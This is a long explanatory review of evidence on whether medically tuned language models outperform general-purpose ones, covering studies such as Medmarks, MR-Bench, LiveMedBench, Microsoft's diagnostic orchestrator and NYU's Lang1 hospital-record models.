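Google announced Med-PaLM in late 2022, having adapted it from Flan-PaLM, a general-purpose model, using a small set of example answers written by clinicians. Med-PaLM scored 67.2% on the MedQA exam questions, above the usual pass mark of about 60%. But *Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023) reported 67.6% for Flan-PaLM, so the medical training had not produced the exam result. The training did improve the longer answers. Clinicians judged 92.6% of Med-PaLM's replies to health questions consistent with scientific consensus, against 61.9% of Flan-PaLM's.

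Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on MedQA in 2023, 19 points above its predecessor, Med-PaLM. Google had changed the base model, the medical fine-tuning and the prompting together, so the rise does not measure the effect of medical training alone. Later that year, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4 scored 90.2% without any medical tuning. Their method, Medprompt, changed only what the model received as input. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system finds solved questions similar to each exam question and shows them to the model as examples. It also asks each question several times with the answer options in a different order and combines the replies, which cancels out any preference for, say, option A. The result showed that a general-purpose model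 could beat the best medical model of its day, but not whether medical tuning would have improved GPT-4 as well.

In 2024 several groups compared medical models with the general-purpose models they were built from, known as base models. In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues tested seven medical language models this way. They chose the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits the medical model can make its base model look worse than it is, and they counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant. The medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. In *Biomedical Large Language Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models on Unseen Medical Data*, Dorfner and colleagues used difficult cases from medical journals. The medical model OpenBioLLM-8B got 30% of one set right,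 while the general-purpose Llama 3 of the same size got 64%.

### Medical models and their bases in Medmarks

More recent medical models have done better. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, ran 61 models on 30 public medical benchmarks. A program can check the answers on 19 of them, which include exam questions and clinical calculations. On the other 11, language models graded free-text replies. The summary measure is a win rate, which for one dataset is

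(models outscored + ½ × models tied) ÷ all other models.

The overall figure is an average of this across datasets, with somewhat more weight given to larger ones. The figure measures rank, so a rise of 0.05 does not mean five more correct answers per hundred questions.

The table gives win rates on the checkable tasks for five medical models and their base models. "B" stands for billions of parameters, also called weights. Qwen is a family of general-purpose models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Baichuan is a Chinese developer that tunes Qwen models for medicine.

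| Base model | Medically tuned version | Base's win rate | Tuned version's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 (100B) | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

Four of the five medical models beat their base models, and for both MedGemma models and AntAngelMed the gains held on most of the datasets. Some of the improvement from tuning may have little to do with medicine, however. Baichuan-M2 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, while its base model answers directly. Reasoning training usually raises medical scores by itself, as Warner and colleagues found with general-purpose models.

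Running costs raise the same doubt about other pairs. The researchers estimate that the checkable tasks cost $81 to run with MedGemma 27B and $12.50 with Gemma 3 27B, and $138 with AntAngelMed and $35 with its base. These estimates are rough, because the researchers had not optimised the software settings for every model. Each tuned model is the same size as its base, so most of the difference probably comes from longer answers. A better test of medical training would give both models in a pair the same amount of reasoning.

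Baichuan-M3 is the most informative case because its base was already a strong reasoning model. After medical training, it did slightly worse than that base on the checkable tasks, but its win rate on the free-text tasks rose from 0.516 to 0.568, the third highest after GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1. It also cost less to run, at $482 against $806 for the base.

However, the training may have damaged Baichuan-M3's ability to use software tools. Warner and colleagues gave some models a calculator and a code interpreter for clinical calculations, and concluded that Baichuan-M3 had apparently lost its base model's ability to call such tools. Baichuan-M3 did worse on 77 calculations when the tools were available, and in 96% of those it never used one. Some general-purpose models left the tools unused about as often, so the evidence is suggestive at best. The possibility still matters because a clinical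 product may need its model to call a search engine or a dose calculator.

Medical models, like small ones, also tended to ignore instructions about answer format. The researchers' grading program accepted correct answers in unexpected formats. A strict grader would have made medical training look less useful, and hospital software that expects a fixed format may be just as strict.

### Better at exams, worse at hospital decisions

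Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models, all with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with the base models they were built on, using eight existing benchmarks. Twelve beat their bases. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have faulty weights. MedGemma 4B averaged 51.6% and its base 44.0%, a gain of 7.6 percentage points, or about 17% in relative terms. BioMed-R1-8B averaged 61.3% and its base, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 51.5%, a gain of 9.8 percentage points, or a relative gain that the researchers round to 20%.

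Medical tuning improved nearly every base model, but the highest average, 66.0%, came from Qwen3-8B, a model without medical tuning. Qwen3-4B, which is half the size and also untuned, averaged 62.5%, higher than any of the 13 medical models. A buyer looking for the best small model would therefore have chosen one without medical tuning.

Medical training also lowered some scores, which the averages hide. AlphaMed-8B, a medically trained version of Llama, scored 70.5% on MedQA, compared with Llama's 51.8%, but on JMED, a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, it scored 29.4%, compared with Llama's 42.5%. Ren and colleagues think the likely reason for poor results on JMED is that most of the training text for these models is in English.

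They then built a harder test, MR-Bench, from 1,000 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, an anonymised database of American patient records. In one task, the model is given a patient's diagnoses, history and part of the medication list, and has to fill in the missing drugs. In the other, it has to select the procedures the patient needed. Each question has eight options, and several may be correct. Where possible, the wrong options in the medication task include drugs that would interact dangerously with the right one.

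Several medical models that had beaten their base models on exams scored below them here. MedGemma 4B scored 26.9%, compared with 37.1% for its base. Nearly all of the decline was in choosing procedures, where accuracy fell from 50.4% to 32.4%. By contrast, all nine medical models built on Llama beat their bases. The best of them, MedS³-8B, scored 43.3%, compared with 28.5% for Llama 3.1. Qwen3-8B, which has no medical tuning, scored slightly higher, at 43.6%.

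Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to the training data, most of which comes from exams or from text that other models generated and may not resemble hospital records. That is plausible, since a model can learn the patterns of exam questions along with the medicine. The answer format may also have contributed, because most exam questions don't have eight options and several correct answers, and medical models also tended to ignore answer formats in Medmarks.

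### Continued pretraining on German medical text

Another form of medical tuning is continued pretraining on plain medical text. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tried this in German in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They argue that data protection rules push German hospitals towards models small enough to run on their own computers, and that such models have been trained on too little German medical text.

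To find that text, the researchers had a language model label about 260,000 documents, sampled from a large collection of German web pages, as medical or not. Three people checked 100 of the labels and largely agreed with them. The researchers then trained a much smaller and cheaper program on the labels and ran it over all 428 million documents. It kept 7.3 million documents, about 2% of the collection, containing 5.1 billion words.

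Next, the researchers trained three general-purpose models on this text for two full passes: Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which each have about 7 billion parameters, and Mistral-Small, which has 24 billion. All three had already learned to follow instructions, and further training on plain text can erode that skill, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. To restore that skill, the researchers merged each retrained model with its original by calculating new weights that lie between those of the two. They hoped the merged model would keep the retrained model's medical knowledge and the original's ability to follow instructions.

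| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

These are average scores on four German medical tests, with standard errors of about 1.6 points. The two small models gained six to seven points, which is unlikely to be chance. The large model's three-point gain is less certain.

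Head-to-head comparisons of longer answers, judged by GPT-4.1-mini, showed a clearer difference between the model sizes. The merged Qwen model beat the original Qwen model 66% of the time. Medical training also raised its share of wins against the untuned 24B model from 9% to 31%, but it still usually lost to this general-purpose model, which is three times its size. The merged 24B model lost to its original more often than it won, despite better exam scores. Doll and colleagues suspect that this was caused by the merging method, whose settings they had not adjusted for larger models.

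GPT-4.1 also checked answers to 216 questions for faults. After training, invented facts, contradictions and overconfidence became less common in both small models, but their answers grew wordier. The original Mistral model mixed languages within 12 of its answers, while the merged version did so in 207. The Qwen model went through the same procedure without developing this problem. A developer therefore can't assume that a procedure that worked on one base model will be safe on another.

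### How tuning can do harm

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, looked inside a tuned model to see how its behaviour had changed. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a medically tuned version, on medical vocabulary, where one would expect medical training to help. When asked to pick the right definition of a term from five, the general-purpose model got 76.1% right and UltraMedical 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. The models were also shown a term in a sentence from a patient's record and asked whether it was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The general-purpose model scored 58.8% and UltraMedical 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

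On the jargon test, UltraMedical was wrong and the general-purpose model was right on 368 items. In 367 of these, UltraMedical had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. Its most confident answers were also right less often than its confidence implied.

To find the cause, Keng and Sun used the fact that the model's score for each possible answer is a sum of contributions from many internal components:

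score for an answer = sum of (weight × contribution) over all components.

Every weight in this sum is normally 1. Researchers can measure how accurate each component would be by itself, and can change its weight without retraining the model. Largely the same components mattered in both models, so medical tuning did not seem to have moved the relevant knowledge. UltraMedical did rely more heavily on a few components that favoured the answer "jargon". When the researchers adjusted the weights, they reduced one of these to almost zero, and the model stopped labelling "tablet" and "addiction" as jargon. UltraMedical's score rose to 56.1%, still below that of the unadjusted general-purpose model.

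Limitations in the study weaken this finding. The terms came from a dataset in which experts had marked words in patient records that people with a seventh-grade education would find hard. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary language if its medical definition was close enough to an everyday one in Wiktionary. Experts had therefore flagged even the "ordinary" words as difficult, and UltraMedical's answers partly agree with them. The study also compares only one pair of models, and UltraMedical's training differed from Llama's in ways besides its medical content. Keng and Sun tried to make a controlled version but could not get a reliable one.

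On other tests, run by Ren and colleagues, UltraMedical beat Llama 3.1 by more than six points on the eight exam-style benchmarks and by 12 on MR-Bench. Tuning can evidently strengthen a tendency that helps on many medical questions but hurts on others. Developers and buyers who look only at exam scores would miss the harm.

### Tuned models against the best general-purpose models

Most of the evidence so far concerns small models. The broadest comparison with the best models is *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which collects new cases every week from four online medical communities. It tested 38 models on 2,756 cases posted since January 2023, about 57% of them in English and the rest in Chinese. Each case includes a question and a verified physician's reply. A language model turns the reply into about six criteria, and GPT-4.1 marks the tested model's answer against them with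 a scoring rule like HealthBench's.

In Yan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%, followed by GPT-5.1 with 38.5% and Grok 4.1 with 28.3%. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6% and beat most of the general-purpose models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 18.3%. MedGemma 27B, with 5.9%, was close to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given these results, the paper's conclusion that general-purpose models "consistently outperform" medical ones is too strong. Yan and colleagues compared the two kinds of model as groups and did not compare each medically tuned model with its base model, so the ranking doesn't show what medical training added to any of them.

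The grading is another reason for caution about exact scores. When two physicians marked a sample of 50 cases, the correlation between their scores and the automatic ones was 0.54. The criteria also come from one doctor's reply to a forum post, so an answer that gives different but equally sound advice loses points. However, the automatic grader, GPT-4.1, does not seem to have been biased towards its own maker's models across the board, since it scored itself at 13.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 17.0%.

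More medical knowledge might not help the leading models much, because few of their errors seem to come from gaps in knowledge. Yan and colleagues took the 100 worst answers from each of several top models and had GPT-4.1 classify the causes. Between 35% and 48% of the errors came from neglecting details of the patient's situation, such as another illness or a reason to avoid a drug. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each accounted for no more than about 8%. Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues (2025), in *CareMedEval dataset*, found a related weakness when they tested models on a French exam in the critical reading of medical research. No model, general-purpose or biomedical, chose exactly the right set of answers on more than half of the questions, and models had particular trouble with statistics and study limitations. Writing out intermediate reasoning improved the results considerably, which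 again suggests that factual knowledge was not the main obstacle.

### Model size, the age of the base and shelf life

Medical training has so far helped small models most. In Medmarks, the gain was 0.057 for the 4B model, 0.041 for the 27B model and 0.035 for the 100B model, and it disappeared at 235B. The gain also shrank between the 7B and 24B German models. However, these models differ in more than size, and a model that already scores well has less room to improve.

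The strength of the base model may matter more than its size. HuatuoGPT-o1 applied the same medical training recipe to two base models of nearly equal size. On MR-Bench, the recipe raised Llama 3.1 8B from 28.5% to 37.3%, a relative gain of 31%. It raised Qwen2.5 7B, the stronger base, from 40.4% to 41.0%, a relative gain of 1.5%. The Qwen version still had the higher final score, so a developer using this recipe would have done better to choose the stronger base than the one that improved most.

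A newer base model can improve performance more than medical training on an older one. On the eight benchmarks that Ren and colleagues used, the best medical version of Qwen2.5 7B gained 5.2 points over its base. Qwen3-8B, from the next generation and with no medical tuning, scored 11.4 points higher than the Qwen2.5 base. In Medmarks, the untuned Qwen3 8B had the same win rate as MedGemma 27B, a medical model over three times its size. But a newer base is not always better. Baichuan-M2, a medical model built on Qwen2.5 32B, scored slightly lower than the untuned Qwen3 30B on the checkable tasks (0.552 against 0.559) but clearly higher on the free-text tasks (0.476 against 0.413).

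A tuned model therefore stays competitive for only a limited time, even though it never loses its advantage over its own base. Warner and colleagues left many older medical models out of Medmarks because they considered both the models and their bases badly outdated. General-purpose models become outdated just as fast. GPT-5.5 had already replaced GPT-5.2, the leader on LiveMedBench, when Feng and colleagues ran their survey in June 2026. But a customer can switch to the newer general-purpose model, while the developer of a medical model has to tune the new base and test it again. Tuning may also improve the new base less than it improved the old one. Baichuan's training improved Qwen2.5 on the checkable tasks, but when the company moved to Qwen3, only the free-text advantage remained.

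Medical knowledge goes out of date. On LiveMedBench, 32 of the 38 models scored lower on cases posted after their training data ended. The cause could be outdated knowledge, older cases appearing in the training data, or newer cases being harder. Yan and colleagues also let six models look up medical sources for cases from January 2026. Qwen3-14B improved from 8.7% to 15.5%, while GPT-5.2 improved only from 36.8% to 37.2%. Retrieval can therefore give a small model some of the knowledge that a developer might otherwise try to add by tuning.

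None of these studies compares a frontier model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic with a medically tuned version of itself. Warner and colleagues expect that tuning the best general-purpose models would improve them further. Exam scores might not rise much, since tuning has produced only small gains in already strong models, but Baichuan-M3's better free-text answers suggest that any improvement may be in how a model advises on a case.

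## Why general models might score higher

Oermann and colleagues suggested scale, alignment and reasoning across fields as reasons why the general-purpose models did better at NYU. Two other possible reasons are that developers replace general-purpose models more often, and that retrieval distracts the models inside clinical tools. All five are plausible, but most of the evidence for them comes from other systems, because outsiders cannot change one part of OpenEvidence or UpToDate Expert AI and test how the answers change.

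### Scale, alignment and reasoning

Scale means the number of weights in a model and the amount of text and computing power used to train it. A larger model can retain more of what appears only rarely in its training text, which includes much of medicine. Medmarks gives a rough measure of the effect. Going from the 4B to the 27B version of Gemma 3 raised the win rate on checkable tasks by 0.14, more than twice the gain from medically tuning the 4B version. But model size explains the NYU result only if the general-purpose models there were larger than the models inside the clinical tools, and none of the companies publishes those sizes.

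The evidence for alignment is better, at least for the long answers that the NYU physicians rated. Training on example answers improved Med-PaLM's long answers but not its exam score. However, clinicians wrote the examples, so the result is evidence both that alignment improves answers and that medical tuning can achieve it. A company that sells a clinical tool could train its model the same way.

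Training for general use may leave models with habits that do not suit diagnosis. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, which describes a Microsoft system that gives general-purpose models a medical procedure to follow. They suspect that the procedure overrides these habits, but they did not test either idea separately.

The third proposed cause is reasoning that a model learns in other fields. Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and an algorithm makes the approaches that led to a right answer more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this training because they have many problems whose answers a computer can check. A model that learns there to check an intermediate result, or to abandon an approach that isn't working, may do the same when making a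 diagnosis.

Reasoning models seem to diagnose more accurately than models that answer directly. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a study from Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed both doctors and the older GPT-4. Some of the cases were real emergency patients, whom the model diagnosed at several points between triage and admission. In the Microsoft study, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 78.6% of a set of difficult cases, while GPT-4o, which answers directly, solved 49.3% with the same prompt.

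These models differ in more than their reasoning training, so the comparisons do not isolate its effect or show that training in other fields matters. Ren and colleagues point out that AlphaMed learned step-by-step medical reasoning through reinforcement learning on multiple-choice medical questions, with no worked examples to imitate. Perhaps the practice problems can come from medicine itself. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on mathematics and code and another on medical problems, using equal computing power, and then compare them on patient cases.

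### Release cycles

Developers of general-purpose models release a new version every few months. A company that builds a clinical tool on another company's model has to test each new version with its own search system and instructions before switching. Even a tool first built on the best available model will therefore sometimes run on an older one. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the lag on MedQA and HealthBench was partly due to the researchers testing the clinical tools months before the general-purpose models.

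This explanation overlaps with the other three, because something makes a new release better, such as scale or reasoning. It also implies that rankings will depend on the date of the test. A company can shorten the lag by designing a product that works with any model. Nori and colleagues recommend this so that health systems don't have to "version chase". It is not publicly known whether OpenEvidence or UpToDate can switch models that easily.

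### Retrieval that distracts

A retrieved passage about a similar but different condition can lead a model to the wrong answer. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect. Vishwanath and Oermann also led the *Nature Medicine* study, so the earlier paper does not independently support their later conclusions.

The researchers first added an irrelevant sentence to each MedQA question. The sentence contained a medical term from one of the wrong options. In one question, a man lies on the floor outside his apartment, smelling of alcohol and slurring his speech. The added sentence says that his aunt has a friend who carries candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o cited the candy and wrongly diagnosed low blood sugar. Such sentences reduced accuracy by 1.3% to 17.9%, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Proprietary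 models lost just under 4% on average and open general-purpose models almost 11%. Open models with medical tuning lost 9% to 10%, so the tuning gave them no significant protection. Telling models to ignore irrelevant information did not help either.

The researchers then gave the models excerpts from *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, a standard textbook, along with the original questions. Most models became less accurate, with changes ranging from a loss of 10.3% to a gain of 1.9%. Excerpts that matched the question more closely did not improve accuracy any more than the others.

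This is a reason to be careful with retrieval, but it doesn't show that retrieval makes a good clinical tool worse. A MedQA question already contains all the patient details needed to answer it, and the models had presumably learned most of the textbook facts in pretraining, so the excerpts had little to add. Models may not have learned recent guidelines, however, and retrieval did help on the newest LiveMedBench cases, at least for a small model.

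Retrieval itself also cannot explain the results in *Nature Medicine*, because the general-purpose models there had web search turned on too. For retrieval to have played a part, the clinical tools would need to have had worse search results, or models that were worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. The distraction experiment fits the second possibility, because models with higher ordinary MedQA scores lost less accuracy in it. In that case, the weakness would be in the base model, and retrieval would only expose it.

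### Why finished products cannot reveal the cause

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a company can choose between two base models and can tune either of them for medicine, with these results on some test:

| Base model | Without medical tuning | With medical tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 | 85 |
| Newer | 90 | 91 |

The company sells the tuned version of the older model, and a hospital compares it with the newer model without tuning. The product loses by 85 to 90. An observer might conclude that medical tuning is useless or harmful, although it improved both models. The five-point deficit is the difference between two effects:

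(90 − 80) − (85 − 80) = 10 − 5 = 5.

The hospital sees only the scores of 85 and 90, and other explanations fit them equally well. The older base might have scored 88 and lost three points through tuning, in which case the remedy is to stop tuning. Or the company might have used the newer base untouched and lost five points through a bad search system, in which case the remedy is to repair the search. Only in the original example is the remedy a newer base. More test questions would not show the hospital which explanation is right, because they would only make the same two scores more precise.

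A factorial experiment could separate the effects of the base model, medical tuning and retrieval. Researchers would build eight systems from two base models, each with and without medical tuning and with and without retrieval. They would keep everything else the same, including the questions, the standing instructions and the amount of reasoning allowed, and raters would not know which system had written an answer. For each of the three parts, the eight systems would form four pairs that differ only in that part. Averaging the score differences across those four pairs would give the part's effect.

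In the invented table, which leaves out retrieval, tuning adds an average of (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 points and the newer base adds an average of (10 + 6) ÷ 2 = 8 points. There is also an interaction between them, because tuning adds four points less to the newer base than to the older one. This interaction matters most to a company deciding whether to keep tuning, because the company will be working with newer bases from then on.

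Retrieval probably needs more than two settings. The textbook experiment suggests that unhelpful passages harm weak models' performance most, while Yan and colleagues' results suggest that a weak model can gain most from useful passages. Testing with no library, a good library and a poor one would raise the number of systems from eight to twelve.

Even this design would not separate scale from alignment and reasoning, because it would treat the base model as a single part. To separate them, researchers would need versions of one model that differ only in size, or only in one stage of their later training. They can get fairly close with open-weight models, but only OpenAI or Google could run the full experiment on GPT or Gemini.

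### Medical training inside general-purpose models

A model sold as "general-purpose" may still have been trained on medical material, and there are good reasons to think that the leading developers' models were.

The physicians' criteria in OpenAI's HealthBench describe in detail what doctors want from an answer. A developer can use such a benchmark to choose between versions of a model, which pushes the model towards physicians' preferences even if none of the benchmark's conversations are in the training data. Google made Med-PaLM and MedGemma, so it has the examples and expertise to give Gemini similar training.

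These companies also have a growing commercial interest in doing so. 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that since September 2026 healthcare organisations have been able to connect patient records from Epic, a major records system, to OpenAI's ChatGPT for Healthcare. It is much less clear how much medical feedback goes into the underlying models, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not publish their full training data. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that this secrecy prevents firm conclusions about why proprietary models resist distraction better.

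Medical models also often learn much of their medical reasoning from general-purpose ones. Developers have a stronger general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1, write out its reasoning on medical problems, then train their own model to imitate it. Ren and colleagues describe this practice, called distillation, as more prevalent than having a model generate its own examples from a small expert-written set.

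If the general-purpose models at NYU had received extensive medical training, the claim that such training matters little would lose most of its support, because their higher scores would be just as consistent with medical training being decisive. The scores would still support a narrower claim about suppliers, that large developers do the medical training better than specialised companies or apply it to better base models. A hospital might care only about that. But the scores would mislead somebody deciding whether to fund medical training if the general-purpose models had received more of it than the specialised ones.

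A developer could settle much of this question by training two versions of a frontier model, one with health examples and physician feedback in its later training and one without, and having blinded clinicians compare their answers. Removing medical text from pretraining as well would cost far more and answer a less practical question, since no company is likely to sell a model trained without any medical text.

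### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

Nori and colleagues built the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and tested general-purpose models with and without it. They changed no model weights, so the comparison separates the model's contribution from that of the engineering around it.

The SDBench test uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The system being tested starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must then ask questions, order tests and decide when to give a final diagnosis. A second language model has the complete case and releases only what the system asks for. If the published case does not include a test, this second model makes up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would hint that it was the wrong test to order. A third model marks the diagnosis, and the cost of the tests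 is estimated from a price list.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors who debate before every step. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, the second chooses tests that would distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for errors.

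One patient was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and had swallowed hand sanitiser. With a plain prompt, o3 investigated antibiotic toxicity, ordered tests including a brain scan, and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the orchestrator, the same model considered toxins available in the hospital, asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

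Microsoft published a later version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026 (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). Antipov (*Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, 2026) and 凤凰网 report its main figures, which Microsoft obtained using GPT-5. The table compares them with the 2025 version's and includes the estimated cost of diagnosis per case.

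| Model | Plain prompt | With the orchestrator, no budget limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025 version) | 78.6%, $7,850 | 81.9%, $4,735 |
| GPT-5 (2026 version) | 78.9%, $8,409 | 83.2%, about $5,430 |

Most of the accuracy comes from the models. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 percentage points under the same plain prompt, while the orchestrator added only 3.3 points to o3's score, which was not statistically significant. Running several panels in parallel and combining their conclusions took o3 to 85.5%, a significant gain of about seven points. The orchestrator added 4.3 points to GPT-5's score, or about 13 more cases out of 304. Physicians who could consult reference material solved 36.1% of the cases. GPT-5 with the orchestrator beat them by about 47 points, and GPT-5 alone beat them by about 43. However, the physicians were generalists working alone, and hospitals usually bring in specialists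 for cases like these.

The engineering helped weaker models more, and it added 11 points on average across the models in the 2025 study. That gain would have taken GPT-4o to about 60%, still far below o3 with a plain prompt, so an old model with excellent engineering could easily score below a new model with none. The invented example showed the same pattern with tuning. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) likewise reports that stronger base models account for much of the improvement and that the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

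As well as improving accuracy, the orchestrator cut the estimated cost of diagnosis with GPT-5 by about a third. A version with a budget scored 80.9% at $2,241 per case, slightly more accurate than GPT-5 alone at roughly a quarter of the cost. These savings are the orchestrator's largest benefit, and a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss them.

It is harder to say how much of that benefit is medical. Physicians helped design the system, and roles such as choosing tests reflect clinical practice. But having a model argue with itself and combining several attempts are general techniques, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. They compared the orchestrator with a minimal prompt, so the gains may partly come from making the model reason for longer. A better control would be a panel of the same size with no medical roles.

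Antipov notes that all 15 authors work for Microsoft and own its shares, and that nobody has independently replicated the results yet. The set of difficult cases also contained no healthy patients, so it could not be used to measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Memorisation seems a smaller worry, because the system did about as well on the 56 newest cases. Nori and colleagues had kept these aside during development, and most were published after the models' training data ended. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess but has not given a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

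Feng and colleagues attributed OpenEvidence's lead in their survey to targeted engineering, and the orchestrator fits that explanation. The best performer on this test was a specialised system with a general-purpose model inside, so general-purpose models and specialised products do not seem to be entirely separate options.

### If general-purpose models improve more slowly

Much of the case against specialisation depends on how fast general-purpose models improve. A product tuned from last year's base model outperforms this year's untuned model if tuning added more than the base improved over the year. In the invented example, tuning raised the older base from 80 to 85, but the newer base scored 90. If the newer base had scored 82, the tuned product would have won by three points. Slower progress would also give a company longer to earn back the cost of tuning before it had to tune a newer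 base.

The Microsoft results hint at such a slowdown. With a plain prompt, GPT-5 solved almost exactly the same share of the cases as the older o3. But the two figures come from different versions of the study, and scores may be near the highest achievable on this test. Physicians who checked the automatic marking in the 2025 version disagreed with it on only five of 112 diagnoses, and thought it too strict on four of those. Some of the remaining cases may be nearly impossible to solve from the published details. Scores on LiveMedBench are much lower, which leaves more room for improvement.

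Slower progress in base models would not by itself make specialisation more valuable again, because the gain from tuning has also tended to shrink as base models get stronger. That gain would have to shrink more slowly than the improvement from one general-purpose model to the next. This seems most likely where a specialised developer has information that is not on the open web, since even a larger general-purpose model cannot learn from records its developer has never had. Ren and colleagues mention EHR-R1, for example, whose developers trained it on 3.5 million records covering patients over time.

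Microsoft is also pursuing this possibility. The company says in Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* that it is working with Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, on "a frontier AI model designed specifically for healthcare". Microsoft's orchestrator got most of its accuracy from general-purpose models, so the company presumably expects medical training to add something that better engineering around those models cannot. Comparing the new model with its base model, with and without the orchestrator, would be a good test of that expectation.

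## Tasks where specialised models do better

A general-purpose model can learn only from what its developer collected, and much medical information never reaches the open web. Hospitals have to keep patient records private, and these records hold information that no textbook covers, such as which claims a local insurer tends to reject. Hospitals also archive millions of scans and heart tracings, while the web has mostly the few that somebody chose to publish. A narrow subspecialty may have few published cases of any kind, and much of its practical knowledge may be unwritten and known only to a small number of experts.

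Some hospitals cannot let patient data leave the building, so they have to choose among models they can run on their own computers. This may rule out the best general-purpose models.

### Predicting outcomes from hospital records

Some of the best evidence on hospital records comes from NYU Langone, where Oermann and colleagues had found that general-purpose models did better. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of language models called Lang1. The team trained them from random weights, rather than tuning an existing model, on an equal mix of web text and the hospital's own notes, which covered 11.7 million patients between 2003 and 2023. Most of the results are for a version with 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

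The researchers then set five prediction tasks, each based on a single note. A model had to predict from a discharge note whether the patient would be readmitted within 30 days. It had to predict from an admission note whether the patient would die in hospital, how long the stay would last, how much chronic illness the patient had, and whether the insurer would refuse to pay. The right answers came from the hospital's records. All the test notes were written in 2024, after the last of the training notes, as they would be in real use.

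The scores are areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). For readmission, this is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted than to a randomly chosen patient who was not, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Tuned on the tasks | Mean AUROC | Lowest and highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1, 1B | Yes | 85.2% | 76.7%, 95.9% |
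| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama, 70B | Yes | 80.5% | 70.4%, 91.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Yes | 72.4% | 64.4%, 78.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, 671B | No | 72.5% | 60.4%, 94.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 59.5% | 49.4%, 69.8% |

Lang1 did poorly on these tasks before tuning. In the first version of the paper, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported scores between 43% and 56% for the untuned 1B model. The model learned to predict patient outcomes from labelled examples, which pair notes with what actually happened, rather than from its earlier training on millions of notes. For readmission, it was tuned on up to 362,259 examples.

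Much of the model's performance came from training on labelled examples. A model trained from random weights on all the readmission labels, with no pretraining, scored 4.7 points below the pretrained version. That puts it at roughly 72%, about level with DeepSeek R1, which scored at most 71.1% on this task. Pretraining on hospital notes mattered more when labels were scarce. With only 100 labelled examples, Lang1 scored 17.9 points higher than a Llama model of the same size that had been trained further on published biomedical text, so medical literature was a poor substitute for the notes.

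The advantage also doesn't seem to depend on a particularly powerful language model. Lang1's average is only slightly higher than NYUTron's, which many of the same researchers built in 2023 with about a tenth as many parameters. However, NYUTron needs a separate model for each task, while one version of Lang1 can do all five with almost no loss in performance.

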